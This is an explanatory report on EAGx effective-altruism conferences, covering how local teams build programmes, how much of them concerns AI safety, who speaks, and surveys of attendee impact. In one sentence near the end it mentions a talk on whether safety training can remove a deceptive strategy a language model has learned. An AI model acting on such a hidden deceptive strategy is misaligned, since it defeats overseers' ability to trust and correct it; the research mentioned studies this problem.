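# AI safety at EAGx conferences: sessions, speakers and the balance of causes

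## What is an EAGx conference, and who decides its programme?

EAGx conferences are regional conferences on effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money, and then act on the answer. Local teams organise the conferences with money and help from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which supports the wider movement without directing it. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) traces the movement to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to the most effective charities. People in EA call the broad problems they work on cause areas. The organisers of EAGxOxford 2026 list global health, animal welfare, AI safety and biosecurity (protection against pandemics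 and biological weapons) as examples.

AI safety is work to reduce the risks of advanced AI. It includes alignment, which is technical research on making AI systems do what people intend, and AI governance, which is work on the laws, policies and institutions that steer the technology. Nolan and Forlini report that it became an EA cause because many people in the movement believe advanced AI has a good chance of destroying humanity unless someone finds a way to make it follow human instructions and values. Anyone who accepts even a weak version of that belief will rank AI high when comparing causes by how much good is at stake. CEA's head, Zachary Robinson, said in *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), an AFP report published by eNCA, that AI safety now gets the most emphasis of any cause, but that global health and development has received much more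 money for many years.

### EA Global, EAGx and EA Summits

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) supports three series of in-person conferences, including EA Global (EAG) and EAGx. CEA's own staff run EA Global, choosing the content, deciding on applications and managing production. Local organisers do those jobs at an EAGx, according to CEA's *What are EA Global and EAGx Events?*, and CEA provides funding, advice and tools such as the event app. The "x" comes from TEDx, the community-run version of the TED talks.

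EA Summits are the newest and lightest of the three. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) piloted them in 2024 in Brazil, Nigeria and South Africa, and its *Announcing EA Summits, a new CEA-supported local event series* gives their main purpose as introducing newcomers to EA ideas. EAG and EAGx mainly serve people who already know those ideas and want to take them further. A Summit can also be a trial run for an EAGx. The pilots in Brazil and Nigeria drew enough interest for CEA to plan EAGx conferences there in 2025, and CEA now expects to support a Summit first in most new locations.

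The table below gives the Centre for Effective Altruism's (CEA's) descriptions of each series, published with its 2025 calendar (Centre for Effective Altruism, 2025), and the typical sizes listed on its *Apply to run an EAGx or EA Summit* form. The attendance figures come from *CEA is growing again* (Li, McCurdy and colleagues, 2026) and count each person once per series.

| | EA Global | EAGx | EA Summit |
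| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Organiser | CEA's events team | Local team, with CEA funding and regular check-ins | Local team, with a small grant and little CEA oversight |
| Intended audience | People from anywhere who are acting on EA ideas or plan to | People from one region who know the core ideas, plus professionals from nearby fields | Newcomers, with experienced people as mentors |
| Size | 1,600 at London in 2023 | 200–1,000 | 30–300 |
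| Events in 2025 | 3 | 10 | 9 |
| People attending in 2025 | 2,943 | 3,238 | 1,095 |

Slightly more people attend EAGx conferences than EA Global, across three times as many events. EAGx attendance rose 13% from its 2024 level of 2,866, although the published table lists the increase as 20%.

Arthur Malone, who coordinates EAGx at CEA, puts the cost of each event in 2024 and 2025 at $70,000 to $280,000, including organisers' pay and travel support for attendees. CEA aims for a paid team of four to six people who together spend up to 1,500 hours over four to eight months. A Summit costs $10,000 to $30,000.

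CEA and the local teams announced nine EAGx conferences for 2026. A post by Malone lists the first three, and CEA's *Upcoming conferences* lists the other six.

| Announced dates, 2026 | Conference |
| --- | --- |
| 20–22 March | EAGxCDMX (Mexico City) |
| 24–26 April | EAGxNordics (Stockholm) |
| 2–3 May | EAGxDC (Washington DC) |
| 21–23 August | EAGxBerkeley |
| 29–30 August | EAGxSingapore |
| 19–20 September | EAGxIndia |
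| 25–27 September | EAGxOxford |
| 13–15 November | EAGxBerlin |
| 27–29 November | EAGxAustralasia |

All of these dates have passed, but an announcement is weaker evidence that a conference took place than a report from the event. Malone has explained that CEA sometimes announces a conference before the venue contract is complete, and that dates have moved or fallen through as a result. The calendar also included three EA Globals. *EA Global 2026* (IvanB, 2025) announced San Francisco in February and London in May, and the third was in New York in October. AFP's reporter interviewed people at the New York conference, so it certainly took place.

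### What happens at an EAGx

An EAGx usually lasts a weekend. Its talks and panels are similar to those at other conferences, and speakers can choose whether to take questions. In workshops, participants do exercises on topics such as career planning. Meetups bring together people who share a cause area, profession or background, and in "speed friending" strangers have a series of short conversations. At the career fair, organisations have stalls where they talk to potential recruits.

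During office hours, a speaker or other expert takes questions from a small group in a room at a fixed time. The organisers of EAGxNYC, the first EA conference in New York, found in 2023 that some attendees thought office hours were a series of private meetings with the speaker, which caused confusion at several sessions. They suggested "Group Q&A" as a clearer name.

Attendees also hold private meetings, called one-to-ones. Each attendee writes a profile in an app called Swapcard, saying what they work on and what help they want or can offer. Any attendee can then ask any other, including speakers, for a meeting. One-to-ones run all weekend alongside the programme, but organisers do not put them on it.

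The organisers of EAGxBerkeley 2022, held in Oakland that December, estimate that 550 to 600 people came. The conference had about 50 speakers, 110 sessions and 31 organisations at its career fair. EAGxNYC, the following August, had about 510 registrations, 70 speakers, 89 sessions and 20 organisations at its fair. Berkeley could have more sessions with fewer speakers because both session totals include meetups, speed friending and office hours as well as talks, and a meetup needs no speaker. Between 10 and 20 of Berkeley's speakers were local people who only held office hours or sat on a panel. Any percentage of "sessions" at an EAGx therefore depends on what the organisers counted.

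### How a local team builds the programme

The Berkeley organisers give the clearest account of how a programme is put together. The team formed in June 2022, started a list of possible speakers in mid-August, settled the speakers by mid-October and had a timetable by about 1 November, a month before the conference began.

The Berkeley team began with a long list of names and gave priority to people who lived nearby, who cost less to bring and are more likely to say yes. Next, the team decided which themes it definitely wanted and what the conference was for, given who was likely to attend. These decisions can give a cause more or less space in the programme. The team chose a strong focus on AI safety because of the conference's location and who was applying, and made a similar choice about workshops on rationality.

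CEA saw the list only after this, when the team sent it to Ollie Base of CEA's events team and to CEA's Community Health team, which deals with interpersonal problems at events, for review and further suggestions. The organisers then wrote to a few people in each cause area and kept inviting people until enough had accepted. Many speakers came with a title and slides. When a speaker had no fixed idea, the organiser in charge of content worked out a subject with them or asked them to join a panel on careers in their field.

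The timetable was a spreadsheet with every room and every hour. The organiser first placed speakers who had requested fixed times, then filled the gaps, trying to avoid clashes between speakers from the same cause area and keep the timetable fairly balanced. The speakers were then asked to confirm their slots. By this stage, the acceptances have already fixed how many sessions each cause will have, so the organiser can only balance when those sessions take place.

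A single member of the local team can end up deciding the programme. Elika, the Berkeley organiser who handled speakers and the programme, also wrote most of the strategy documents, and says with some regret that the conference became more her own vision than the team's. In New York, too, one member of the core team was responsible for both content and production. The contacts and interests of whoever holds this job, and how early they start, may strongly influence a programme of a hundred sessions.

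Local teams can depart much further from the usual model. The EAGxNYC team considered a public introduction to EA for New York's charities and activist groups, a conference for students, and a conference limited to fewer causes. When a possible venue would have put them in competition with an animal advocacy conference, they also considered a longtermist conference, which would have focused on the long-run future and the risks to it, including AI. They had only about five months, so they dropped these ideas and ran the default broad programme.

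CEA has most of its influence before any of these decisions are made, when it chooses which proposals to fund and assesses each budget separately. Its application form includes questions about why the event should happen and what is special about the region, but not about what share of the programme each cause will get.

### What CEA asks organisers to achieve

Ollie Base commented on the EAGxCambridge retrospective, the local team's report on its 2023 conference, and described the guidance he gives EAGx organisers. CEA supports these events primarily to connect the community, on the theory that people achieve more through deep collaborations and that a conference helps them find collaborators. Its secondary aims are to introduce attendees to useful ideas, build newcomers' social networks and help start EA groups in new places. Organisers can add their own goals. The Cambridge team's goals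 were, in order of priority, to connect the UK community, bring in people on its edges and inspire people to act on good reasoning.

CEA's main measure, the number of new connections, follows from the first goal. The Cambridge survey defined a connection as "a person you feel comfortable asking for a favour", which can be someone the attendee has just met or an old acquaintance they would not have felt able to approach before. The Cambridge organisers estimated 4,200 new connections at about £53 each, including their own pay. Attendees rated around 1,700 of these as potentially "impactful", meaning that the contact might speed up their path to doing good, for example by leading to a job or a joint project. The measure does not depend on the subject of the talks, so a new contact in animal welfare counts as much as one in AI safety.

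The number of new connections is a rough measure, because attendees estimate it themselves shortly after an enjoyable weekend. The EAGxBerkeley survey, which only 34% of attendees answered, found an average of 8.1 new connections each. In New York, the survey average was about 10.8, while a count of contacts made in Swapcard gave 13.4 per person. The Cambridge team warned that people generally don't know how impactful a given connection is. A case-control survey posted in July 2024 and listed on the EA Forum's *EAGx* page found no change in attendees' behaviour or attitudes after six months.

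Organisers nonetheless agree that one-to-one meetings are the most important part of the weekend. The Berkeley team remarked that these meetings matter most even though the programme takes so much work. The EAGxOxford organisers say that people average a dozen of them and that most report getting most of the value from them. CEA says it uses an application process to filter attendees so that these meetings will be better. A talk gives everyone in the room the same information, and many talks go online afterwards, though the New York team found that most recordings from earlier EAGx events had fewer than 100 views. In a one-to-one, a student can discuss her own plan with someone who hires in the field. The Cambridge organisers heard of an internship that came out of their conference, and suspect that a few deep collaborations like that account for most of the benefit.

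The programme still affects these meetings, because every invited speaker is one more person to meet and possible applicants use the list of speakers to judge whether the conference is for them. But someone can go to three talks on AI and spend every meeting on global health, or the reverse. Berkeley's respondents reported 9.5 one-to-ones each. If they were typical of the 550 to 600 people there, the weekend included about 2,700 private meetings, which a count of its 110 sessions by cause area leaves out.

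## How much of the programme is about AI safety, and why?

Nine of the 42 talks and workshops at EAGxCambridge in 2023, about a fifth, were about AI. This is the best public count for any EAGx, because the organisers sorted the sessions themselves and knew what was in them. They left out meetups. The largest group, with 15 sessions, was "meta-EA", sessions about the effective altruism movement itself, such as how to run a local group or choose a cause.

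CEA also put 19 of the Cambridge talks on YouTube, and their titles give a rough check on the organisers' figures.

| Subject | Talks and workshops, organisers' count | Recorded talks, sorted by title |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 9 (21%) | 4 (21%) |
| Meta-EA | 15 (36%) | 4 (21%) |
| Other existential risks | 6 (14%) | 5 (26%) |
| Animals | 4 (10%) | 2 (11%) |
| Global health and development | 4 (10%) | 3 (16%) |
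| Biosecurity | 4 (10%) | 1 (5%) |
| Total | 42 | 19 |

Existential risks are threats of human extinction or the permanent collapse of civilisation. Many people in EA count AI and engineered pandemics among them, but the organisers gave those two their own rows.

AI's share of the programme depends heavily on whether the 15 meta-EA sessions are counted. It is 21% with them and a third of the remaining 27 sessions without them. The 21% figure is better for judging how much of the timetable was about AI, and the one-third figure for judging how the organisers divided the space between causes, since a talk on how to get the most out of a conference doesn't compete with malaria or pandemics in the same way. AI had more than twice as many sessions as global health, animals or biosecurity.

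The total of 42 is the sum of the organisers' six groups, so it would exclude any session that fitted none of them. A talk on AI and biological weapons could also have gone into either of two rows.

Sorting the recorded talks involved more guesswork. Three of the 19 titles mention AI or alignment, which would make 16%. The fourth AI talk is an interview with David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, and its title contains only his name. A talk on infecting volunteers to develop vaccines went under global health but could have gone under biosecurity, and two talks by Anders Sandberg on the far future went under existential risks because no other category fit better. Moving one talk changes a share by five percentage points, so the exact match at 21% is partly luck. Still, the recordings make it unlikely that the true figure was, say, 50%.

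### Longtermist sessions and AI sessions

Some estimates are much higher than 21%. In a 2022 exchange on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, one commenter estimated that "AI/longtermist" topics outnumbered everything else by roughly 3:1 at that year's EA Global and EAGx conferences. Longtermist sessions include biosecurity and nuclear risk as well as AI. Another commenter, who couldn't find the agendas of past EAGx events, went through EA Global London instead and got a ratio of about 4:3.

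The London figure came with a list of 21 session titles, 12 of them longtermist. Only four of the 21, or 19%, were plainly about AI. These were a role-play exercise about AI futures, a demonstration of a tool for studying the insides of a transformer (the type of neural network behind modern language models), a session on how worried people should be about AI, and a workshop on possible AI safety research projects. The other eight longtermist sessions covered biosecurity, weapons of mass destruction, information security, the United Nations and recruitment, among other subjects.

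The Cambridge count excludes meetups. Excluding them from the London count too removes two community events and a speed-meeting session, leaving AI with 4 of the remaining 18, or 22%. The real share was probably lower, because the commenter had already dropped topics that belonged to neither side, such as founding startups. London was also an EA Global, not an EAGx, so its programme is weak evidence of what local teams were doing.

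It is also unclear which sessions count as longtermist. The same commenter doubted whether biosecurity and nuclear war belong in that category, since a pandemic or a nuclear war would kill people alive today and nobody needs a theory about the far future to want to prevent one. Counting the three London sessions on biosecurity and weapons of mass destruction as non-longtermist changes the ratio of longtermist to other sessions from 4:3 to 3:4.

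At Cambridge, AI, biosecurity and the other existential risks had 19 sessions, while animals and global health had 8. That ratio, about 2.4:1, is close to the 3:1 in the first comment. AI alone had 21% of the Cambridge sessions, so the ratio does not mean there were two or three AI talks for every talk on anything else. Still, someone who came for global health would have had reason to find the programme lopsided, with four sessions on their subject and 19 on existential risks.

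### Berkeley: a deliberate choice

The EAGxBerkeley team focused strongly on AI safety in 2022 because the San Francisco Bay Area has many AI safety organisations. This gave the team plenty of possible speakers nearby and many applicants interested in the subject.

The supply of speakers affects the balance of causes. In the Bay Area, the team's preference for nearby speakers favours AI even before anyone has discussed causes. The same preference favoured rationality, the study and practice of clearer thinking. Many people from that community live around Berkeley, and the team had a lot of them run workshops.

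The evidence about applicants is a little weaker, because applications opened in early to mid-October and the team had settled its speakers by the middle of that month. The team must have been partly predicting who would apply, although more than 500 people had already filled in a form to hear when applications opened. That prediction was probably safe in Berkeley.

The Berkeley organisers published no breakdown by cause for their 110 sessions, so the share about AI is unknown. It may well have been larger than Cambridge's 21%.

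### Cambridge: who got the invitations

The Cambridge conference had nine sessions on AI and four on global health, although nobody had decided on an AI-heavy programme. The team's content plan gave equal top priority to AI risk, global health and poverty, and biosecurity. Animals and global priorities research, which is academic work on which problems matter most, came second. The team also hoped to include nuclear war, better reasoning and institutional decision-making, climate change, and conflict between great powers.

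The team leader, who was also in charge of content, later published the response rates. The last column below follows from the other two.

| Subject | People invited | Share interested | People interested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 23 | 39% | 9 |
| Animals | 13 | 46% | 6 |
| Global health and development | 14 | 43% | 6 |
| Meta-EA | 26 | 65% | 17 |
| All global catastrophic risks except AI | 23 | 48% | 11 |
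| Biorisk | 15 | 33% | 5 |
| Other | 4 | 25% | 1 |

The biorisk row seems to be part of the row above it. Without those 15 people, that row has 8 invitations and 6 interested people, and the 6 matches the number of sessions on other existential risks. If that is right, the team invited 103 people, 22% of them for AI. AI then had 21% of the sessions.

So the number of invitations explains most of the gap. The team invited 23 people to speak about AI and 14 to speak about global health. Of the AI group, 39% were interested, compared with 43% of the global health group, and one more yes from the AI group would have closed that difference. At the same response rate, the team would have found about ten interested global health speakers from 23 invitations, instead of six.

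A smaller part of the gap arose later. AI had nine interested speakers and nine sessions, but global health had six interested speakers and only four sessions, and animfields related to animals also had fewer sessions than interested speakers. People and sessions don't match one to one (Sandberg gave two of the recorded talks), so this is only weak evidence that more people dropped out or shared a session in those fields.

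The EAGxCambridge team leader explained from memory why so many invitations went to AI speakers. One of the people working on content came from the AI safety field, and about halfway through planning, the leader asked him to specialise in AI. The leader was covering all the other causes while running the conference, so AI got more hours than any other cause and had the longest list of possible speakers. Shortly before the conference, the team found it was short of sessions and sent a large batch of invitations from its lists, which by then were full of AI people. The leader described this as a choice, under severe time pressure, to give up some variety of causes to have enough content.

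The response rates support the first half of this story, since the surplus is in the invitations. We have only his recollection of the reasons for the surplus, but it is easier to believe because it reflects fairly badly on his own planning. His account also implies that a small accident of staffing can roughly double a cause's presence. If the extra helper had come from global health, the two figures might have been reversed.

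Meta-EA sessions grew for a different reason. The plan didn't list them as a priority, but they became the biggest group because 65% of the people invited for them were interested. The leader attributes this to people inside the movement, especially those who work on building it, being more likely to reply. He advised later organisers to start early and keep checking the balance as replies come in.

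### New York: what applicants wanted

The organisers of EAGxNYC, held in New York in August 2023, found that applicants' interest in AI safety and governance "far outpaced" their interest in other causes. They tried to match the programme to those interests at short notice, and most of the extra work went into finding experienced AI professionals to speak. They had too few AI speakers for their audience, whereas the usual complaint about EA conferences is that they have too many.

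The organisers suspected that they had partly caused this by not announcing speakers or talks in advance. They thought that if they had publicised some of the non-AI sessions earlier, more people interested in those subjects might have applied, and the audience would have fitted the programme better.

This is a reasonable guess, but it doesn't explain why people interested in AI applied, since the organisers hadn't announced the AI talks either. Perhaps they expected any EA conference to have plenty for them, while someone working on farm animals or malaria wanted to see a line-up first. Or perhaps more people in and around New York cared about AI that summer. About 655 people applied, and the organisers have no comparison group that saw the line-up before applying.

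If the guess is right, it complicates the reasoning of the Berkeley organisers, who took applicants' interest in AI as given when planning. That interest is partly a result of earlier choices if people decide whether to apply partly by looking at the programme or remembering last year's. A team that gives AI more space because its applicants want it will tend to attract applicants who want it even more. None of the organisers tested this, though they could do so fairly easily by announcing a mixed set of speakers before applications open and comparing applicants' stated interests with the previous year's.

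New York published no split by cause either, so nobody can say from its 89 sessions whether the late search for AI speakers succeeded.

### Has the share grown since 2022?

The organisers' reports and summaries for later conferences don't contain the numbers needed for a fair comparison with Cambridge. Such a comparison would count talks and workshops but not meetups, speed friending or office hours, and would treat a session as an AI session if its title or the organisers' label puts it under AI safety, alignment or governance. It would give AI's share of sessions both with and without meta-EA sessions in the total.

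| Conference | Attendees | What the organisers counted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EAGxAustralia, September 2023 | 279 | 56 invited speakers |
| EAGxLATAM, Mexico City, February 2024 | 253 | No session total |
| EAGxAustralasia, Sydney, November 2024 | 259 | 42 talks, workshops and meetups; 37 speakers |
| EAGxVirtual, 2024 | More than 1,000 | More than 25 meetups and 20 office hours, besides talks and workshops |
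| EAGxCDMX, Mexico City, March 2025 | 182 | No session total; 67% of talks in Spanish |
| EAGxNigeria, Abuja, July 2025 | 290 | 21 talks, lightning talks and workshops; 8 meetups; 21 office hours |
| EAGxAustralasia, Melbourne, November 2025 | 242 | No session total |

The Sydney figures come from *EAGxAustralasia 2024 Public Report*, by Loughhead, Hutton and colleagues, and the online conference's figures come from *EAGxVirtual 2024* (2024). Sydney's total is the same as Cambridge's, but it includes meetups, so the two aren't comparable. The Nigerian organisers followed the Cambridge rule closely enough to give a usable denominator of 21. They list AI safety among their subjects, alongside global health, animal welfare, biosecurity and nuclear security, but don't say how many sessions each had. There seems to be no public count by cause for the 2026 conferences in Berkeley, Oxford, Berlin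 and Singapore, or for earlier ones in Amsterdam and Prague.

Recordings are a poor substitute for full programmes, because differences between years would mostly reflect recording policies. Bergman's unofficial podcast, *EAG Talks*, has collected talks from many EA conferences and labels each with its event. The recordings from EAGxNordics 2023, for example, include one on doing AI safety research away from the main hubs, one on cash transfers and one on radical tactics in social movements. But recording practices varied between conferences. In New York, volunteers recorded a talk only if the speaker asked. The Mexico City team recorded nothing in 2024, to save money, and put its final programme only on Swapcard, although it shared a draft schedule.

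Organisers' stated aims vary. Covarrubias, Alvarado, Salinas and colleagues scheduled fewer talks at EAGxLATAM 2024 so that people would book more one-to-one meetings (*EAGxLATAM 2024 Retrospective*). A year later, the team in the same city tried to include subjects beyond the usual EA causes, and *EAGxCDMX 2025 Retrospective* mentions talks on career planning, rationality, community building and mental health. This broader range would tend to lower the AI share, unless the team also added AI talks.

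In *EAGxAustralasia 2025 Retrospective*, Hutton and Loughhead also preferred fewer and better sessions. They saw no need for a talk and a workshop at every level of experience in every cause area. The six sessions that attendees most often named as particularly good, when asked, were about turning effort into impact, mental health, businesses that donate their profits, aid to the Pacific, mid-career changes and policy advocacy. None of the titles mentions AI. However, the conference had advertised talks on AI safety, and a list of attendees' favourites can't show that there were few of these talks.

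Shorter programmes also make trends harder to identify. Nine AI sessions out of 42 is 21%, but nine out of 30 would be 30%. AI's share can rise just because a team cut other sessions, so any future count should give the number of sessions as well as the percentage.

Counting sessions also treats a full hall and a workshop with eight people as equal. Fodor and Sarre's *Report and Data for EAGxAustralia 2023* gives attendance figures for individual sessions, checked by comparing sign-ups in the app with headcounts in the room. With those figures and a label for each session's cause, someone could work out how much of the audience's time went to AI, which is arguably more interesting than the number of sessions. Comparing Berkeley with Abuja would mostly measure geography, so a series would work better if it followed one conference over time. Australasia is the best place to start because its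 conference has run every year, Hutton and Loughhead led both the 2024 and 2025 editions, and the full 2024 report is 68 pages long.

By a rough count, AI safety accounted for 4 of 18 listed sessions at an EA Global in 2022 and 9 of 42 at an EAGx in 2023, just over a fifth in each case. Two counts from different kinds of conference can't show a trend. It's plausible that AI safety's share has grown since then, because CEA's head says it now gets more emphasis than any other cause, and applicants in New York were already asking for more of it in 2023. But nobody has published the session counts that would show whether it has.

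## What do the AI safety sessions offer, and who gives them?

The four recorded AI sessions from EAGxCambridge in 2023 show the range. Nora Ammann spoke about ways to study alignment in natural and artificial intelligence. She ran PIBBSS, a programme that brings people who study brains, evolution and societies into AI safety. Ben Cottier of Epoch, a research group that measures trends in AI, spoke about the rising cost of training AI systems, which matters for governance because it limits who can afford to build the most capable ones. Esben Kran, founder of Apart Research, which runs short research contests, explained how to test whether you are suited to alignment research. The fourth session was the interview with David Krueger, then at the University of Cambridge.

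Kran also gave the talk at EAGxNordics that year on doing AI safety research outside the main hubs. The subject suits a regional conference, since most of the audience lives far from Berkeley or London.

EA Netherlands' *The Lineup for EAGxAmsterdam 2025 is Here! Apply by December 8th* (2025) lists the speakers and their employers. Six of the 31 talks and workshops it announced (19%) were about AI.

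| Speaker | Organisation | Subject |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benjamin Todd | 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice | When human-level AI will arrive |
| Charbel-Raphaël Segerie | CeSIA, a French AI safety centre | International limits on AI |
| Will Henshall | Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety | The state of AI governance |
| Benjamin Tereick | Coefficient Giving | Using AI to forecast catastrophic risks |
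| Alexander Müller and Andres Jimenez Nanhekhan | AISIG and DNAIS, two AI safety groups | How to run an AI safety group |
| Antonia Briel | Talos Network, which helps people into AI policy jobs | Careers in EU AI policy |

Todd's title, "AGI in 2032, Not 2027", gives his forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual task as well as a person. The date affects career plans, because a student has time for a doctorate before 2032 but probably not before 2027. Segerie had co-led a campaign for "red lines", things that no one should ever allow AI to do, which more than 200 prominent people signed. His session was about how to turn that appeal into binding agreements between governments.

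Kristian Rönn made a broader argument at EAGxNordics 2024, according to the abstract in Bergman's podcast. Rönn left Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to found Normative, a carbon accounting company. He thinks people drift towards whatever succeeds in the short term, even when it threatens their values or their survival. He calls this a "Darwinian trap" and blames it for bad workplaces as well as the risks from nuclear war, climate change and AI. A simple example would be an AI company that slows down to be careful and loses its market to one that doesn't. Rönn proposes more cooperation and the use of accounting methods to measure and track what matters. This is harder for AI than for carbon, because a tonne of carbon dioxide is a much clearer unit than anything available for the danger of an AI system.

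### Talks for newcomers

Some sessions assume no knowledge of AI. At EAGxAustralia 2022, James Fodor explained machine learning, neural networks and other basic ideas to people who wanted to "understand what all the fuss is about". David Quarel introduced AI safety at the same conference in a session of eight-minute talks.

People wanted this even at EA Global. In a March 2022 forum thread, *What EAG sessions would you like on AI?*, one person who admitted knowing almost nothing about AI risk asked for a beginners' talk on it. Another wanted separate sessions for people deciding whether to prioritise AI safety, people who had decided to work on it and people already doing so. Todd's, Kran's and Ammann's talks would suit those three groups fairly well.

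A third suggestion was a communication workshop in which people would explain AI risk to each other in pairs, get advice on simplifying their explanations and try again with a new partner. Darren McKee, who wrote *Uncontrollable*, a 2023 book about AI risk for general readers, covered communication at EAGxToronto in 2024.

Researchers from the big AI companies are easier to find at EA Global than at EAGx. Ethan Perez and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic both presented their own work at EA Global's Bay Area conferences. Hubinger spoke about whether safety training can remove a deceptive strategy that a model has learned. The EAGx speakers named here come mostly from nonprofits, universities and funders. This partly reflects the audience, but the New York team's search for experienced AI professionals suggests that local teams also find them hard to get.

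Speakers from 2026 are harder to identify. *EAGxBerkeley 2026* planned to put its full programme in Swapcard, which people can open only after the organisers accept them. *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board*, a listing of jobs and events, advertised EAGxSingapore as a way to meet peers working on AI governance, which describes the likely attendees more than the speakers.

### Career workshops, panels and fairs

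Briel's session in Amsterdam was unusually specific, because it covered one field in one region. EA Netherlands credits Talos with getting more than 100 people into AI governance roles and says that 70% of its alumni have moved into jobs at places such as the EU AI Office and the OECD. These numbers come from an advertisement for the conference, and many of those people might have found similar jobs anyway. But a student can learn from them that such jobs exist and who to ask about them. Talos needs applicants, so Briel also had an interest in promoting these careers.

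Most career sessions cover all causes. At EAGxBerkeley in 2022, attendees named the 80,000 Hours career planning workshop among their most valuable experiences, along with Michael Aird's workshop on theories of change, which are step-by-step accounts of how work is supposed to lead to a good result. The career panels were an easy way to include local professionals who didn't have a talk ready.

In a talk at EAGxNordics 2024, Maria Bækkelie explained how 80,000 Hours selects jobs for its job board, which she had helped to do. The board mostly lists remote positions and ones in Britain and the United States, and she wanted people to be able to apply the same principles where they live. She also warned against relying on 80,000 Hours or treating a listing as an endorsement. Her advice is useful for someone in Oslo who wants to work on AI policy and sees nothing suitable on the board.

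The Berkeley career fair had 31 organisations and got mixed reviews. Some attendees said that learning about new jobs and meeting recruiters there was among the best parts of the weekend. Others found empty stalls. One experienced conference-goer blamed having too few professionals for the number of students, and had noticed the same problem at some meetups. The organisers had to hire someone just to run the fair, but they still recommend holding a fair "100%".

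For 2026, EAGxBerkeley moved to an "opportunity fair" on the opening evening, from 5:30 to 7:30. Holding it on Friday lets attendees who meet a recruiter there book a private meeting for Saturday or Sunday.

### Office hours and mentoring

Office hours let an AI researcher answer ten students' questions in the time that one private meeting would take. The Amsterdam team scheduled them after speakers' talks, when people already have something to ask about. But office hours only work if attendees know what they are. In New York, some people turned up expecting individual meetings, and others didn't know that office hours existed.

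The EAGxNYC team had more success with what it called stewardship. While reading applications, the organisers noted who might make a good mentor or mentee in a particular field, then sent each side a list of names. One mentor invited all fifteen people on their list to a joint one-hour meeting early in the conference, and most of them came. The mentor thought this was a much better use of time than separate meetings, and later private meetings with some of the group were more productive.

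The mentor's idea was much like office hours. The main differences were that the organisers had picked the group and everyone knew it was for mentoring. The group also covered the basics before anyone used a private meeting. The organisers recommend offering every mentor this option.

The Berkeley survey shows why it could help in AI safety. Attendees valued career and research advice from AI safety and governance researchers, and some found mentors or collaborators. But one respondent got many requests from very junior students, often couldn't answer their questions and got little from the conversations. The average age of respondents was 25.6, and one organiser described the target group as mainly American college students. With so many students at a conference, each experienced person gets a lot of requests, especially in a field that many of the students want to enter.

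### What attendees plan to do

In the Cambridge survey, 82% of respondents said that because of the conference they planned to take at least one action from a list, such as changing their degree. Thirty per cent resolved to work full-time for an EA organisation or in a primary cause area, and 14.5% to found an EA organisation.

The 30% would include anyone who decided to work on malaria or to run a local EA group for a living, so it doesn't measure recruitment to AI safety. The answers are also intentions, stated soon after a weekend among people with similar ambitions. It would be extraordinary if one respondent in seven founded an organisation, and the organisers advise treating the answers with some caution.

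The team had tried to produce this kind of response by asking speakers to include things the audience could do and giving priority to practical workshops, such as one on founding a charity. They also heard of people who applied for particular jobs or funding because of the conference. The New York organisers heard of likely hires and new research collaborations. Such cases are better evidence than a resolution on a form, but neither team published a count of them, either overall or for AI.

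### The study that found no change

In *Case-control survey of EAGx attendees finds no behavioural or attitudinal changes*, Fodor and Tidmarsh (2024) tried to measure what attendees did after the conference without asking them to judge it. Both were on the committee for EAGxAustralia 2023, so they had reason to hope to find an effect.

They surveyed attendees shortly before the conference and again six months later. They put the same questions to people who hadn't attended, whom they found mainly through the conference mailing list and EA Facebook groups, and compared the changes in the two groups. The final sample was 38 attendees and 40 others. About 42% of those who answered the first survey had dropped out by the second.

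Some questions were about behaviour, such as how much people had donated and when they had last applied for a job at an EA organisation. Respondents also rated, from 0 to 4, how much priority the movement should give to various causes, including AI risk. If the conference had persuaded many people to care more about AI, the average rating for AI risk should have gone up. It didn't change significantly, although any shifts in opposite directions would have cancelled out.

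Across 20 numerical measures, the only significant difference was in donations, which fell by an average of A$1,263 among non-attendees and rose by A$43 among attendees. Fodor and Tidmarsh don't attribute this to the conference. Many Australians donate in June, at the end of the tax year, so a September survey about the past six months included those gifts and a March one didn't. Without the three largest donors who seemed to follow this pattern, the difference shrank to A$341 and was no longer significant.

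The comparison group is a weakness. Before the conference, attendees already knew 12.9 people in EA well enough to ask for a favour, compared with 4.9 for people in the comparison group, and were much more likely to have recently applied for EA jobs. The method allows for different starting points, but it assumes that the two groups would have changed in the same way without the conference. That is a strong assumption if, as the authors suspect, one group was mostly students and the other included more established professionals.

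Ollie Base of CEA's events team, posting as OllieBase, thanked the authors, called the result useful and said CEA probably wouldn't change its theory of how the conferences do good. He thought the study very likely had too few people to detect a real effect reliably. He also said many of the questions measured secondary goals. CEA mainly wants attendees to find new jobs, opportunities and collaborators, and thinks much of the value comes from a few people.

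The point about statistical power is right for small effects. A commenter on the study calculated that, with groups of this size, it had only a 22.8% chance of detecting an average change of 0.2 points on one of its scales. The average would change by that much if one person in five moved up one point. A study would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Base's point about a few people is also hard to dismiss, because if one attendee in ten had made a major career change, the sample would have included about four of them.

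His reply is less convincing for the question about favours, which is nearly the same as CEA's definition of a connection. If the Australians had each made 8.1 new connections, as Berkeley's attendees reported, and kept them, their average would have risen by more than 60%, which even a small study would probably have detected. Perhaps many connections fade within six months, or people count generously just after the event. Base acknowledged that CEA aims for connections and found the lack of a lasting effect interesting. In another comment, he said that people often forget conference conversations by the time CEA surveys them three to six months later.

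Fodor and Tidmarsh suggest a stronger test in which organisers would admit a random half of about sixty borderline applicants and follow both halves for six months. This would deal with the mismatch between the groups, but with only thirty people in each, the study would have even less statistical power. It would also provide little evidence about the strongest applicants, whom organisers would admit anyway. In the comments, one of the study's organisers proposed instead using people who are accepted but can't come, and recruiting them from every EA Global and EAGx for a few years. That could provide a large enough sample, including enough people interested in AI to analyse separately.

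## Does AI safety get too much of the programme?

Some attendees of EAGxBerkeley in 2022 told the organisers that the conference was too focused on AI safety. People also wanted an easier way to tell who was there for AI and who was mainly interested in something else. The organisers didn't say how many people complained, and another respondent praised the variety of the talks. One respondent complained about attitudes more than the timetable, having met people who thought advanced AI was coming so soon that work on diversity or the community's own health was a distraction.

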